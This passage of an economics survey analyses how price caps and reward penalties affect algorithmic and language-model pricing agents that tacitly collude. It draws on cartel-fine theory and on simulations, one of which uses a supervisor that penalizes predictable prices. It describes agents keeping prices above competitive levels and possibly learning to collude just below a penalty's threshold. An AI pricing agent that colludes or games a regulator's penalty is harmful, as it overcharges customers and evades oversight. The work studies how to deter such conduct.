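In this example, a moderate cap raises output by about 11%, as intended, but a cap close to marginal cost reduces output below what an unregulated monopolist would choose. As the cap approaches marginal cost, output falls toward the competitive quantity for the weakest possible demand, which is zero here. If there is some chance that demand will be too weak for any production to be worthwhile, the firm stops producing before the cap reaches marginal cost.

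The result requires demand to vary smoothly. When Earle and colleagues allow only two possible levels of demand, lowering the cap does raise output once the cap is low enough. They consider smooth variation more realistic for a market with many customers. Allowing firms to throw away unsold units does not change their results.

According to Reynolds and Rietzke, Grimm and Zöttl later proved that in this kind of market some range of caps always raises both output and welfare if the number of firms is fixed. That range is difficult to find because it depends on how demand varies as well as on cost. If firms can also decide whether to enter, Reynolds and Rietzke show that there may be no cap that helps.

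A price cap can reduce output and raise prices when firms are risk-averse. Earle and Schmedders (2001), in *Demand Uncertainty and Risk-Aversion*, give examples where this happens even though the cap is above the prices that firms charged without it. The cap removes the occasional very profitable period that made up for the bad ones.

This matters for hotels, airlines and sellers of fresh food, which have to decide on rooms, flights or stock long before the agent sets a price. It doesn't apply directly to an agent that only sets prices for a product the firm can always supply. An airline might respond to a cap by scheduling fewer flights the following year. A simulation with fixed capacity would miss this effect, because its agents would fill the same number of seats under any cap above marginal cost.

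## Reward penalties for pricing above the benchmark

A reward penalty lowers high prices if the benchmark is above the firm's marginal cost and raises them if it is below. The reduction is often smaller than the size of the penalty suggests.

### The penalty as a change in cost

Take a price above the benchmark and a penalty rate $\lambda$ below 1, and collect the terms that contain the price:

$$(p-c)\,q-\lambda\,(p-b)\,q=\big[(1-\lambda)\,p-(c-\lambda b)\big]\,q=(1-\lambda)\left[p-\frac{c-\lambda b}{1-\lambda}\right]q$$

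The factor $1-\lambda$ shrinks the reward at every price by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which price is best. The rest is the profit of a firm with a different marginal cost:

$$\tilde c=\frac{c-\lambda b}{1-\lambda}=c-\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(b-c)$$

Above the benchmark, the best price is therefore the one a firm with an effective cost of $\tilde c$ would choose. The conditions for the Nash and monopoly prices still hold, with $\tilde c$ in place of $c$. The cases below follow from this algebra, not from experiments.

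Suppose first that the benchmark is above cost. With a penalty rate of 0.5 and a benchmark of 1.473, the effective cost in the example market is 0.527. At that cost, a perfect cartel would lower its price from 1.925 to 1.817, which is less than a quarter of the way to the Nash price. Firms that compete stay at 1.473 and incur no penalty.

The penalty affects the cartel's profit much more than its price. Each member earned 0.115 more per period than a competing firm before the penalty, and earns only 0.037 more after it. When a cartel raises its price, the penalty per unit rises but the cartel sells fewer units, so the total penalty grows slowly and does little to discourage the last part of the price increase.

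If the benchmark equals marginal cost, the effective cost is $c$ and the penalty is a tax on profit. It takes the same share of the reward at every price, so the best price doesn't change. A Q-learning agent's updates are linear in the reward, so halving all rewards and starting values halves every value in its table. With the same random picks, the agent charges the same price at every step of training as it would without the penalty.

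A benchmark below marginal cost raises the price. Suppose marginal cost is 1, the benchmark is 0.9 and the penalty rate is 0.5. A firm that sells at cost pays a penalty of 0.05 on each unit. It keeps only half of any price increase, so it must charge 1.1 to break even. With this higher effective cost, competing firms raise their price from 1.473 to 1.563. A higher penalty rate $\lambda$ raises the price further, because the gap between marginal cost and the benchmark is multiplied by $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ and added to the firm's cost. At a penalty rate of 0.75, competing firms would charge 1.736. At 0.9 they would charge 2.22, well above the monopoly price.

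At a penalty rate of 1, the formula for the effective cost no longer applies, and the firm's reward for pricing above the benchmark is $(b-c)\,q$. If the benchmark is above cost, raising the price past it loses customers without increasing the reward per unit, so the firm never wants to exceed the benchmark and the penalty works like a hard cap. If the benchmark is below cost, every unit sold above the benchmark reduces the reward by the same amount, so the firm wants to sell as few as possible. An agent on the standard grid would then charge the highest available price, 1.970.

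An analyst could realistically set the benchmark below cost by mistake. For example, one who sees a price of 1.775 and wrongly assumes a perfect cartel would estimate a benchmark of 0.793. At a penalty rate of 0.5, this gives an effective cost of 1.207, and two partly colluding agents would raise their price from 1.775 to about 1.87. Customers would be worse off than with no penalty, yet the money the regulator collected from the agents could look like evidence that the rule was working.

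### When the price stops at the benchmark

The penalty starts at the benchmark, so the reward has a kink there. A firm may want to raise its price as long as no penalty applies but have no reason to go further once one does. Comparing the gain and loss from a small increase at the benchmark gives the condition for stopping there:

$$b-c\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,m(b)$$

Here $m(b)$ is the margin at which $b$ would be the firm's best price without a penalty. This margin is $\mu/(1-q)$ for a competing firm and $\mu/(1-2q)$ for a cartel, with $q$ taken at the benchmark price. A penalty rate below 1 can therefore work exactly like a cap, and the required rate is lower for firms that collude less.

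The next table shows this for a correct benchmark of 1.473. The last column is for two agents that would charge 1.775 without a penalty, and it assumes they keep colluding to the same degree. That degree corresponds to a conduct parameter of 0.63, which is the weight each agent gives its rival's reward.

| Penalty rate | Effective cost | Price of a perfect cartel | Price of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
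| 0 | 1.000 | 1.925 | 1.775 |
| 0.25 | 0.842 | 1.885 | 1.700 |
| 0.50 | 0.527 | 1.817 | 1.544 |
| 0.75 | −0.419 | 1.674 | 1.473 |
| 0.90 | −3.257 | 1.473 | 1.473 |

A perfect cartel lowers its price to the benchmark only when the penalty rate reaches about 0.89, while the two agents do so at about 0.56. The lower rate is encouraging because pricing agents tend to settle at intermediate prices. But real agents may collude to a different degree when the rewards change, so the last column is a prediction to test in simulations with penalties.

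Now keep the penalty rate at 0.5 and vary the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Effective cost | Firms compete | The two agents | Perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.473 | 1.775 | 1.925 |
| 0.900 | 1.100 | 1.563 | 1.823 | 1.953 |
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.473 | 1.775 | 1.925 |
| 1.200 | 0.800 | 1.286 | 1.680 | 1.875 |
| 1.473 | 0.527 | 1.473 | 1.544 | 1.817 |
| 1.600 | 0.400 | 1.473 | 1.600 | 1.793 |
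| 1.765 | 0.235 | 1.473 | 1.765 | 1.765 |

The perfect cartel's price falls as the benchmark rises, until the benchmark reaches 1.765. At this penalty rate, an estimate that is 0.29 too high gives a lower cartel price than a correct one. The price set by the two partly colluding agents is instead lowest at a benchmark of about 1.52, and above that it follows the benchmark up.

Competing firms also charge exactly the benchmark when it lies between 1.244 and 1.473, as they would under a hard cap. A half-rate penalty thus gives them no relief from a benchmark that is moderately too low. As the benchmark falls below 1.244, their price rises again, returning to 1.473 at a benchmark of 1.000.

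Changes in cost have a similar effect. If the benchmark lags behind cost, the penalty can delay a legitimate price increase and then exaggerate it. Suppose the regulator keeps the benchmark at 1.473 while marginal cost rises from 1. Competing firms absorb the whole increase until cost reaches about 1.24, when their margin has halved. After that, each extra cent of cost adds two cents to the effective cost. At a cost of 1.6, which is above the benchmark, the firms charge 2.08 instead of the 1.98 they would charge without a penalty.

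### Cartel damages follow the same formula

Economists worked out much of this for cartels before anyone proposed it for pricing agents. In the United States, a cartel's customers can sue for damages. Courts calculate the overcharge on each unit sold, which is the amount by which its price exceeded the but-for price (the price without the cartel), and award a multiple of the total. In *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority*, Harrington (2005) asked what price a cartel would choose if it knew it might have to pay these damages.

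In his model, the authority discovers the cartel with some probability in each period. The members then pay the accumulated damages, perhaps plus a fixed fine. Old damages gradually shrink as the evidence becomes harder to use. The probability of discovery depends on how much the price changes, because customers get suspicious when a stable price jumps. The cartel therefore raises its price in small steps until it reaches a long-run level.

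At that level, one more small increase brings in profit now and adds to the damages the cartel may pay later. Harrington combines everything that determines the expected damages into one number:

$$\kappa=\frac{\delta\,\varphi\,\gamma}{1-\delta s\,(1-\varphi)}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the probability of discovery per period at a steady price, $\gamma$ is the damage multiple, $s$ is the share of old damages that customers can still prove one period later, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. The long-run price maximises profit minus $\kappa$ times the overcharge on all units sold. The subtracted term is the reward penalty, with $\kappa$ as the penalty rate and the but-for price as the benchmark.

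Harrington cites an estimate by Bryant and Eckard that a price-fixing cartel has about a 15% chance of indictment in any year. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, old damages fading by 5% a year and single damages, $\kappa$ is 0.61. In the example market, that would lower the cartel's price from 1.925 to about 1.77. Triple damages, as in American law, would raise $\kappa$ to 1.84, enough in theory to remove the overcharge. Real cartels have overcharged for years, so these inputs probably overstate what firms expect to pay. One reason may be that cases often settle for less than the law allows, and Harrington notes that settlements at single damages are not unusual.

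He also found that a lower but-for price makes the cartel charge more, which he calls surprising. In the last column of the table above, lowering the benchmark from 1.6 to 1.2 likewise raises the cartel's price from 1.793 to 1.875. A stricter benchmark increases the penalty on each unit, and the cartel can respond by cutting its price or by raising it to sell fewer units. Raising it is the better response when the penalty depends on actual sales.

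This result applies to cartels that stay together. A lower benchmark also makes collusion less profitable, and if the total penalty is large enough, the firms may not form a cartel at all. The result doesn't give a regulator a good reason to overestimate the competitive price on purpose, because the benefit of doing so applies to a perfect cartel and would disappear for agents that collude less.

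Unlike damages, fixed fines have no effect on the long-run price in Harrington's model. The cartel pays the same fine whatever it charges, and once its price is steady, a tiny further change barely affects the chance of discovery. Fixed fines can still slow the initial price rise or deter the cartel altogether. Garra drew on this contrast when designing a penalty for pricing agents built on language models.

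The conclusion changes if a high price itself attracts attention. A cartel then has a reason to charge less even when the fine is fixed, because a lower price reduces the chance of paying it. Harrington doubts that the price level is the main trigger. If it were, a new cartel's price in his model would jump at once and then decline. The cartels in citric acid, graphite electrodes and bromine instead raised prices over many periods, at least at first.

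A regulator could choose a rule that depends on the level, for example by auditing agents more often when their prices are further above the benchmark. In a one-period version of his model, Harrington shows that if the chance of detection rises steeply enough with the price, the strange result no longer holds and a lower but-for price lowers the cartel's price. Such audits would also need a reliable benchmark, since the regulator would audit competitive firms if its estimate were too low.

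### Fines on revenue

Competition authorities usually don't calculate fines from the overcharge. According to *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo, 2013), the European Commission's guidelines started from up to 30% of a firm's sales in the affected market, and the American guidelines suggested 20%. Both then adjusted the amount for the seriousness of the case and limited the total.

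A fine on revenue takes a share of $p\,q$, so it is a reward penalty with a benchmark of zero. Setting $b=0$ in the formula gives an effective cost of $c/(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the share of revenue fined times the probability of being caught. This is always higher than the real cost, so the cartel sells less and charges more than it would without the fine. Bageri and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that the fine reduces the cartel's revenue from an extra sale but not the cost of that sale.

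They illustrate this with a product that costs 30 to make and that no customer would buy for more than 100. Without fines, a cartel would charge 65. If it expects a 40% chance of being fined 30% of its revenue after running its full course, the fine raises its effective cost to 34.1 and it charges 67. Customers' total gain from buying the product falls by 11%. A 40% chance is high, but lower chances also raise the price.

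Revenue fines also fall unevenly. Bageri and colleagues compared companies that the European Commission had fined and found that total revenue ranged from 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass to 117.4 times at Panasonic. A fine at the same percentage of revenue would take about 20 times as large a share of profit from Panasonic as from Nippon Electric Glass. A reward penalty with a benchmark far below cost would likewise take a larger share of profit from firms with thin margins, which may well be the most competitive ones.

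Fines on revenue can raise the price a cartel charges, but high enough fines deter cartels, so the total effect on customers is unclear. Bageri and colleagues expect the harm from the higher price to be greatest at intermediate levels, where the fine is large but doesn't deter the firms. A pricing agent under a reward penalty doesn't separately decide whether to join a cartel. It learns only from the reward, so the penalty's effect on its best price matters more than deterrence in the legal sense.

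### A penalty on the price gap alone

The perverse effects above all arise because a firm can reduce its penalty by selling less. The regulator can prevent this by charging for the price gap alone:

$$(p-c)\,q-k\,\max(p-b,\,0)$$

Every increase in price above the benchmark now adds $k$ times that increase to the agent's penalty, however many units it sells. The penalty always pushes the price down, even if the benchmark is below cost. As long as the price stays above the benchmark, the benchmark's level doesn't affect the best price, only where the penalty begins and how large it is.

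*Penalizing Cartels* (Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph, 2014) argues for fines based on the overcharge multiplied by the quantity that firms would have sold under competition, which the cartel can't change. In the paper's model, firms sell identical products, so the competitive price equals marginal cost. The overcharge on units actually sold would therefore equal profit, and a fine on it would leave the monopoly price in place.

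If the fine is calculated with the competitive quantity instead, and demand is linear, the price falls in proportion to the expected penalty. For example, if the competitive price is 1, the monopoly price is 1.5 and the penalty rate times the chance of detection is 0.3, the cartel charges 1.35, so the fine removes 30% of the overcharge. Katsoulacos and colleagues compare this overcharge fine with fines on profit and on revenue that deter the same share of cartels, and find that customers do best under the overcharge fine and worst under the revenue fine.

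In the example market, each firm sells 0.471 units at the Nash price. A penalty of half the overcharge on that fixed quantity means a $k$ of 0.236. The table compares it with the half-rate penalty on units sold:

| Benchmark | Penalty applies to | Firms compete | Perfect cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | Units sold | 1.473 | 1.817 |
| 1.473 | Fixed quantity | 1.473 | 1.740 |
| 0.900 | Units sold | 1.563 | 1.953 |
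| 0.900 | Fixed quantity | 1.252 | 1.740 |

With a correct benchmark, the fixed quantity lowers the cartel's price further. When the benchmark is far too low, the fixed quantity pushes competing firms' prices down to 1.252 instead of up to 1.563. Customers would welcome the lower price at first, but a firm with substantial fixed costs might not survive it. After paying 0.083 per period in penalties, each competing firm would earn a profit of 0.040, compared with the normal 0.223.

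The weakness of this form is that $k$ depends on the units used to measure sales. Garra's simulations use the same demand formula but multiply all sales by 100, which makes profits 100 times as large. A $k$ of 0.236 would lower the cartel's price there only from 1.925 to 1.923. Similarly, if the number of customers doubled and the regulator didn't update $k$, the cartel's price would rise from 1.740 to 1.84.

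A rough quantity is good enough, though. If the regulator used the 0.416 units each firm sells at a price of 1.775, the penalty would be only 12% weaker than with the competitive quantity. Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren (2025), in *How the design of cartel fines affects prices*, point out that any constant outside the cartel's control would keep the advantages of an overcharge fine, which they consider important because the competitive quantity is hard to calculate.

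Setting the benchmark remains the harder problem. Most of this literature treats the competitive price as known and compares only how well different types of fine work. In a later paper, *Penalizing on the Basis of the Severity of the Offence*, Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph acknowledge the criticism that overcharge fines are costly to implement and leave firms uncertain about the law.

### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

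Engilbertsson and colleagues tested the three types of fine in a laboratory with 279 participants. Groups of three sold an identical product that cost 47 per unit, and total sales were 100 minus the lowest price. They could discuss prices in a chat if all three voted for it, but each period carried a 20% risk of being discovered and fined. The fine was the participant's whole revenue, 2.33 times the profit, or 1.85 times the overcharge on a fixed quantity.

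The theory predicts cartel prices of 79.4 under the revenue fine, 73.5 (the monopoly price) under the profit fine, and 63.7 under the overcharge fine. All three fines are about 546 at those prices, so differences in behavior should come from the type of fine, not its size.

As predicted, cartels charged the most under the revenue fine and the least under the overcharge fine. Under the revenue fine, their prices exceeded the monopoly price. Groups without a cartel stayed close to the competitive price under all three fines. The type of fine did not significantly affect how often participants formed cartels, although the theory had predicted that collusion would be hardest to sustain under the overcharge fine.

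This is good evidence that people who can talk to each other and use a profit calculator find the most profitable price given the fine. Learning agents have neither advantage and must learn the effect of a penalty from noisy rewards. But a penalty built into the reward applies in every period, so the agent doesn't have to learn from a rare and delayed fine.

### Penalty rates that rise with the overcharge

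A regulator can also keep the penalty on units sold but raise its rate as the price rises further above the benchmark. Suppose the rate is proportional to the overcharge and reaches 0.5 at a price of 1.775, so a firm charging that price pays the same as before. With a correct benchmark, a perfect cartel would then charge 1.684 instead of 1.817, because each further price increase raises the penalty on every unit more steeply.

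Katsoulacos and colleagues note that, in several earlier models, cartels set lower prices when the penalty rate depends on the overcharge, but they set such penalties aside because they don't match current guidelines. Houba, Motchenkova and Wen (2011), in *Antitrust Enforcement and Marginal Deterrence*, looked for the best fine under legal limits such as proportionality and concern about bankruptcy. Their fine schedule makes colluding at a lower price more attractive than colluding at a higher one.

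The rising rate works better than the flat rate when the benchmark is slightly below cost, because it penalizes small overcharges only lightly. With a benchmark of 0.9, competing firms would charge about 1.17, compared with 1.563 under the flat rate. But their reward per unit would be only about 0.05. If the benchmark were more than 0.15 below cost, no price would bring a positive reward, and the firms would again want to sell as little as possible.

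### Undercutting under a penalty

The calculations so far take the firms' willingness to collude as given, but a penalty also changes what a firm gains by undercutting its rival. Suppose both firms charge 1.775, the benchmark is 1.473 and the penalty rate is 0.5. Each firm earns 0.259 per period after the penalty. A firm that drops its price to 1.473 takes many of its rival's customers and avoids the penalty, so it earns 0.333 for one period. If both firms charge the Nash price from then on, it earns 0.223 per period.

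Under the grim-trigger condition, the firms need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to sustain a price of 1.775 with the penalty, compared with 0.24 without it. The penalty makes undercutting more attractive and reduces what the firms gain by keeping the price high. A hard cap has neither effect on firms that collude below it. At the usual discount factor of 0.95, the firms could still sustain 1.775 under the penalty, but 0.95 is closer to the minimum they need.

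Engilbertsson and colleagues find a related effect for fines based on the overcharge on a fixed quantity. A firm that undercuts the others multiplies its profit without increasing its fine. Fines based on revenue or profit grow with the extra sales, so undercutting is less tempting.

Penalties that depend on detection can have the opposite effect. Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, found that antitrust laws can make a cartel more stable and so let it charge more. His cartels worry about arousing suspicion, whereas an agent with a built-in penalty loses reward for every overcharge, whether or not anyone suspects it. The grim-trigger calculation also assumes that agents weigh future punishment, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute for Q-learning. For agents that keep prices high only because they have stopped experimenting, a larger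 gain from undercutting would matter mainly during training, while they still try lower prices at random.

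## Simulations of pricing agents under penalties

Few researchers have tested penalties on pricing agents, and only one of the experiments below uses a competitive price as its benchmark. The calculations for reward penalties assume that agents find their most profitable price, and experiments can show whether they learn to do so.

### Language models that pay expected damages

Garra tested a penalty on language-model agents. In each period, the model receives a text with its marginal cost, both firms' prices over the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote one period earlier. It writes out its reasoning, updates the notes and sets a price. The model does not change, so it can learn only through the history and the notes. Fish and colleagues designed this set-up and found that GPT-4 set prices well above the Nash price. Garra used a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1,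 in the example market with all sales multiplied by 100. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the results below are averages over the last 50.

The agents' prices depended heavily on one sentence in their instructions. Both versions of the instructions told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The profit-focused version added that it should not do anything that undermines profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

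The penalty follows Harrington's model of cartel damages. The regulator first works out each firm's overcharge on all the units it sold, $h$, and adds part of it to a running total of damages, $X$:

$$h_{i,t}=\max(0,\;p_{i,t}-p^N)\,q_{i,t}\qquad\qquad X_{i,t}=0.9\,X_{i,t-1}+0.15\,h_{i,t}$$

It then sets a probability of detection:

$$\phi_t=0.02+0.8\,\max(0,\;\bar z_t-0.2)+0.5\,\Delta z_t$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the collusion index of the two firms' average price, averaged over the last 25 periods, and $\Delta z_t$ is any rise in the index since the previous period. The probability is zero for the first 24 periods and never exceeds 1. In every period the regulator subtracts the expected damages, $\phi_t X_{i,t}$, from the profit reported to the agent, instead of fining firms at random. The agents are not told that the rule exists.

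Suppose both firms have charged the monopoly price for a long time. The average index is 1 and has stopped rising, so the probability of detection is 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.66. The running total stops growing at 1.5 times one period's overcharge, because the tenth of it that fades each period then equals the new damages. The penalty is therefore 0.66 × 1.5 = 0.99 times one period's overcharge, which makes it a reward penalty with a penalty rate of 0.99.

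The same calculation gives much lower rates at lower prices:

| Steady price of both firms | Collusion index | Penalty rate | Profit before penalty | Profit after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0 | 0.03 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.563 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| 1.650 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| 1.775 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 32.2 | 24.8 |
| 1.925 | 1 | 0.99 | 33.7 | 17.4 |

Under this rule, firms that charge the monopoly price earn less than firms that compete, but moderate collusion still pays. Two firms that coordinated perfectly would earn the most at a price of about 1.65, where they would keep most of the extra profit.

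The penalty also arrives late. If both firms jump from the Nash price to the monopoly price, they earn more than before for 20 periods, until the detection probability and the damages have built up. If they later return to the Nash price, their reward first drops from 17.4 to 8.3, because they stop earning the high margin while the old damages remain. The reward doesn't exceed 17.4 until the eighth period. A language model with 100 periods of history could in principle notice these delays, but a Q-learning agent that observes only last period's prices could easily misjudge the effect of its prices, because the same prices would bring very different rewards at different times.

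### What the damages rule achieved

Garra ran each combination of prompt and treatment seven times. One treatment did not adjust profits but added to the prompt a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might intervene or impose penalties.

| | Profit-focused prompt: price | Index | Runs above Nash | Undercutting prompt: price | Index | Runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
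| No regulator | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.166 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | −0.044 | 4 of 7 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.091 | 2 of 7 |

With the profit-focused prompt, the penalty removed most of the overcharge and did better on average than the warning, though it is unclear how much of that difference is due to chance. With the undercutting prompt, average prices started below the Nash price and rose under both treatments, by 0.12 on the index with the warning and 0.08 with the penalty. Neither treatment gives an agent an obvious reason to raise a price that is already below the benchmark, so these increases may be due to chance. If so, chance could also explain much of the 0.16 gap between the penalty and the warning. Garra tested whether the two prompts led to different prices within each treatment, but did not report a test of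 the penalty against the warning.

Garra also wanted a regulator to make prices less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The difference between the two prompts was statistically significant without a regulator (p = 0.01) but not with the penalty (p = 0.48). But with only seven runs per prompt, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, and the two averages were still 0.17 apart on the index.

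The average of 1.508 probably also includes some runs with much higher prices. Two firms that steadily charged 1.508 would lose about 0.2% of their profit to the penalty, but the firms with the profit-focused prompt lost 4.7% on average in the last 50 periods. Sudden price increases could account for part of this, but a few runs that stayed well above the Nash price would explain it more easily.

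Prices fell further than the change in incentives alone would explain. The price of 1.730 without a regulator corresponds to a conduct parameter of about 0.54. If the agents had kept colluding to that degree, the penalty would have lowered the price to about 1.585. The agents may have coordinated less once high prices became less rewarding, or the difference may be due to chance.

The agents' notes suggest that they kept coordinating, though at a lower price. The group of sentences most typical of the profit-focused prompt was about keeping stable coordination around $1.47, almost exactly the Nash price. Garra searched the notes for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that the agents had inferred that a regulator existed. They mostly used "penalty" for the sales they lost when they charged more than their rival. A real firm would know about the rule and could tell its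 agent, and an agent that understood the formula might aim for 1.65.

Garra calls the results exploratory. They come from one model, whose prices without a regulator were already lower than GPT-4's in the original experiment. Garra chose the penalty's constants to give reasonable enforcement and did not search for the best values.

### Platforms that pay for charging more than average

Chica and colleagues reported an earlier test in 2024, with Q-learning agents. Two platforms each set one price for buyers and one for sellers, and each pays a penalty when either price is above the market average:

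$$\text{reward}_i=\pi_i-\rho\left[\max(p_i^{B}-\bar p^{B},\,0)+\max(p_i^{S}-\bar p^{S},\,0)\right]$$

The bars mark averages over both platforms, and $\rho$ is the penalty coefficient. The average price lies halfway between the two platforms' prices, so the more expensive platform's penalty is $\rho$ times half the gap. The penalty does not depend on how many users join.

Chica and colleagues tested the penalty in two markets where the platforms had reached profit gains above 70% without it. Users in the first market benefit from other users on their own side, as players of online games do, while in the second each side benefits from the other. The profit gain fell sharply as the penalty coefficient rose, reaching about 30% at a coefficient of roughly 0.2 in the first market and 0.3 in the second. The same agents reach this level in a market where users don't affect each other, and Chica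 and colleagues suggest it as one possible target, though it is still above the competitive level. At higher coefficients, profits fell below the competitive level.

The penalty works, which is surprising at first because platforms that share a high price aren't penalized. It doesn't make undercutting more attractive either, because a platform that cuts a shared price isn't penalized before or after the cut.

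The effect probably arises while the agents are still exploring. Suppose two agents in the example market choose randomly from the usual 15 prices. An agent that picks the highest price, 1.970, exceeds the two-firm average by 0.136 in a typical period. One that picks 1.699 exceeds it by 0.036, and one that picks the lowest price never exceeds it. While rivals' prices are random, the rule therefore acts much like a penalty on high prices in general. It also discourages an agent from raising its price first, because the agent is penalized until its rival follows.

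What the agents learn at this stage may last. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learning agents trained together tend to return to their usual prices after a disturbance. If the early penalties lead two agents to settle on a lower price, they may stay there. Chica and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to switch the penalty on only after the agents had stopped exploring. If the explanation is right, the penalty would then have very little effect.

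The profits below the competitive level arise because a strong penalty can keep prices well below the Nash price. If both firms in the example market charge 1.30, each would gain by raising its price, but the first to do so would incur the penalty. At a coefficient of 0.37 or more, the penalty outweighs the gain, so neither firm raises its price.

Chica and colleagues stress that the right coefficient for a regulator to choose depends on the market. It changes with how users affect each other, how much their tastes differ, how good their alternatives are, and how much the platforms value future profit. In a simulation, the researcher can try many coefficients and stop when the profit gain reaches the target, but measuring that gain requires knowing the competitive and collusive profits. So although a regulator can easily observe the market average, setting the penalty correctly requires almost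 the same information as calculating the Nash price.

The agents in these simulations were also extremely short-sighted. Their discount factor was 0.05, while most work on pricing agents uses 0.95. In the example market, a firm that impatient could not sustain even a price of 1.563 with the grim-trigger strategy. Chica and colleagues chose the low value to show that high prices can appear without patience. The penalty may work less well on patient agents, which have more to gain from accepting a loss while waiting for a rival to match a price increase.

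### A penalty rate that adjusts itself

A regulator could avoid choosing the coefficient in advance by letting it adjust. *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (2026) tried such a rule on an agent judged by its revenue per available room, a measure that hotels use. The penalty works in the opposite direction from the others here, because the agent pays for charging less than a reference price. The amount grows with the square of the gap and with the number of units sold. After each round of training, the penalty rate goes up if the average undercutting exceeded a target, and down if it fell short:

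$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\bar c_k-c_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Here $\bar c_k$ is the average undercutting cost in round $k$, and $\eta$ sets how quickly the rate responds.

The agent earned 107.7 per room, close to its target of 107.1, but its prices were not distributed as intended. The paper calls the penalty helpful but brittle. Changes to the reward improved some business measures at the expense of others, such as the average room price or the share of rooms sold.

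The same rule could be reversed to penalize overcharging. The regulator would choose an acceptable average overcharge, and the rule would set the penalty rate. This would remove one source of error but make the benchmark's accuracy more important. If the benchmark were below the true competitive price, honest firms would keep missing the target and the rate would keep rising. With a penalty on units sold and a benchmark below cost, a higher rate makes firms charge more, so the measured overcharge could grow and push the rate up further.

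### A supervisor that penalizes predictable prices

Another approach leaves out the competitive price. In *By Fair Means or Foul*, Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues simulated markets with three or five sellers whose agents used neural networks. Marginal cost was 1.00, the competitive price was 1.01 and the monopoly price was 1.50. In one version, every customer bought the cheapest product. In the other, customers chose at random but were more likely to pick a cheaper product. In both versions, prices ended up above the competitive level and moved in cycles, with agents raising them over several periods and then dropping them sharply.

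Schlechtinger (2024), in *Investigating, Predicting, and Mitigating Collusive Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing AIs*, a dissertation at the University of Mannheim, built a supervising algorithm for this market. It defines collusion by how predictable an agent's prices are. The most successful version works as follows:

1. The supervisor takes an agent's recent prices, between 365 and 3,650 periods of them.
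2. It trains a decision tree, a simple prediction program, to guess whether the next price will be higher, lower or the same.
3. It turns the accuracy of these guesses into a score between 0 and 1. A low score means that the prices were easy to predict, and the supervisor treats this as a sign of collusion.

The reasoning is that if an outsider can predict an agent's prices, its rivals probably can too, which may help them coordinate. Unpredictable prices should therefore make coordination harder.

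Schlechtinger first let the supervisor override the agents' prices when their score was low. The supervisor could reverse a price change, replace it with a random one or repeat the previous change. None of these interventions stopped the high prices or the cycles.

The next version, which multiplied each agent's profit by its score, also failed. In some runs the agents kept the old pattern, and in others they learned very little and priced almost at random. Schlechtinger concluded that such a reward would at best lower the cartel's target profit without breaking up the cartel. A proportional tax on profit fails for the same reason. Multiplying by a low score also shrinks losses, which rewards the wrong behavior. Schlechtinger tried versions that treated losses differently, but these did no better.

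The last version did not reduce an agent's profit until the supervisor had classed its behavior as collusive for a set number of periods, either 5 or 100. The agent then received a penalty of 10,000. A monopolist in this market earns about 25 per period, so one penalty cancels about 400 periods of monopoly profit.

This broke the cycles. Where customers chose partly at random, however, the agents became unpredictable, as the supervisor required, but still charged more than the competitive price. Where everyone bought the cheapest product, the agents stopped overcharging and still made a profit. A seller in that market sells nothing if a rival is slightly cheaper, so not knowing rivals' next prices may be a strong reason to charge less. Schlechtinger shows these outcomes in graphs but gives no average prices or statistical comparison, so it is hard to say how large or reliable the effect was.

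The main weakness is that the method treats predictable prices as collusion. The supervisor would penalize two firms that compete and charge 1.01 in every period, but not two firms that choose random prices around 1.50. In the collusive data that Schlechtinger used to develop the method, a program that always guessed "higher" was right 92% of the time, because the cycles consisted mostly of small increases. The decision tree was right 98.6% of the time. The method may therefore be good at recognizing this particular cycle and poor at recognizing collusion in general. It could not distinguish the pairs of Q-learning agents that settle on a steady price of 1.775 from competitors with a steady price of 1.473.

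Schlechtinger also assumed that all firms would build the supervisor's signal into their agents in the same way, and expects that the results could change if they did not. A firm whose agent ignored the penalty might gain at the expense of the others.

### No tests with a wrong benchmark

A search found no experiment in which the penalty uses an incorrect estimate of the competitive price. Garra's regulator knows the exact Nash and monopoly prices and each firm's true sales. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can lower some agents' prices when the benchmark has no error. It does not show whether the penalty would still help if the regulator had to estimate the benchmark, or whether it would harm firms that compete.

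Garra's formula gives some idea of the effect of benchmark error, because it uses the benchmark to calculate both the overcharge and the collusion index, which sets the probability of detection. Suppose marginal cost rises from 1 to 1.2 and the regulator keeps the old benchmark. Two competing firms would raise their price to 1.650. Once that price had been steady for a while, they would face a penalty rate of 0.26 and lose about 10% of their profit, although they are not colluding. Firms with the old cost that colluded at 1.650 would face the same rate.

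If the regulator instead set the benchmark at 1.60, 0.13 too high, but had the right monopoly price, the best steady price for two perfectly coordinated firms would rise from about 1.65 to about 1.72. The rule also ignores most of the first fifth of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. This protects honest firms when the benchmark is slightly too low, but gives firms more room to collude when it is too high.

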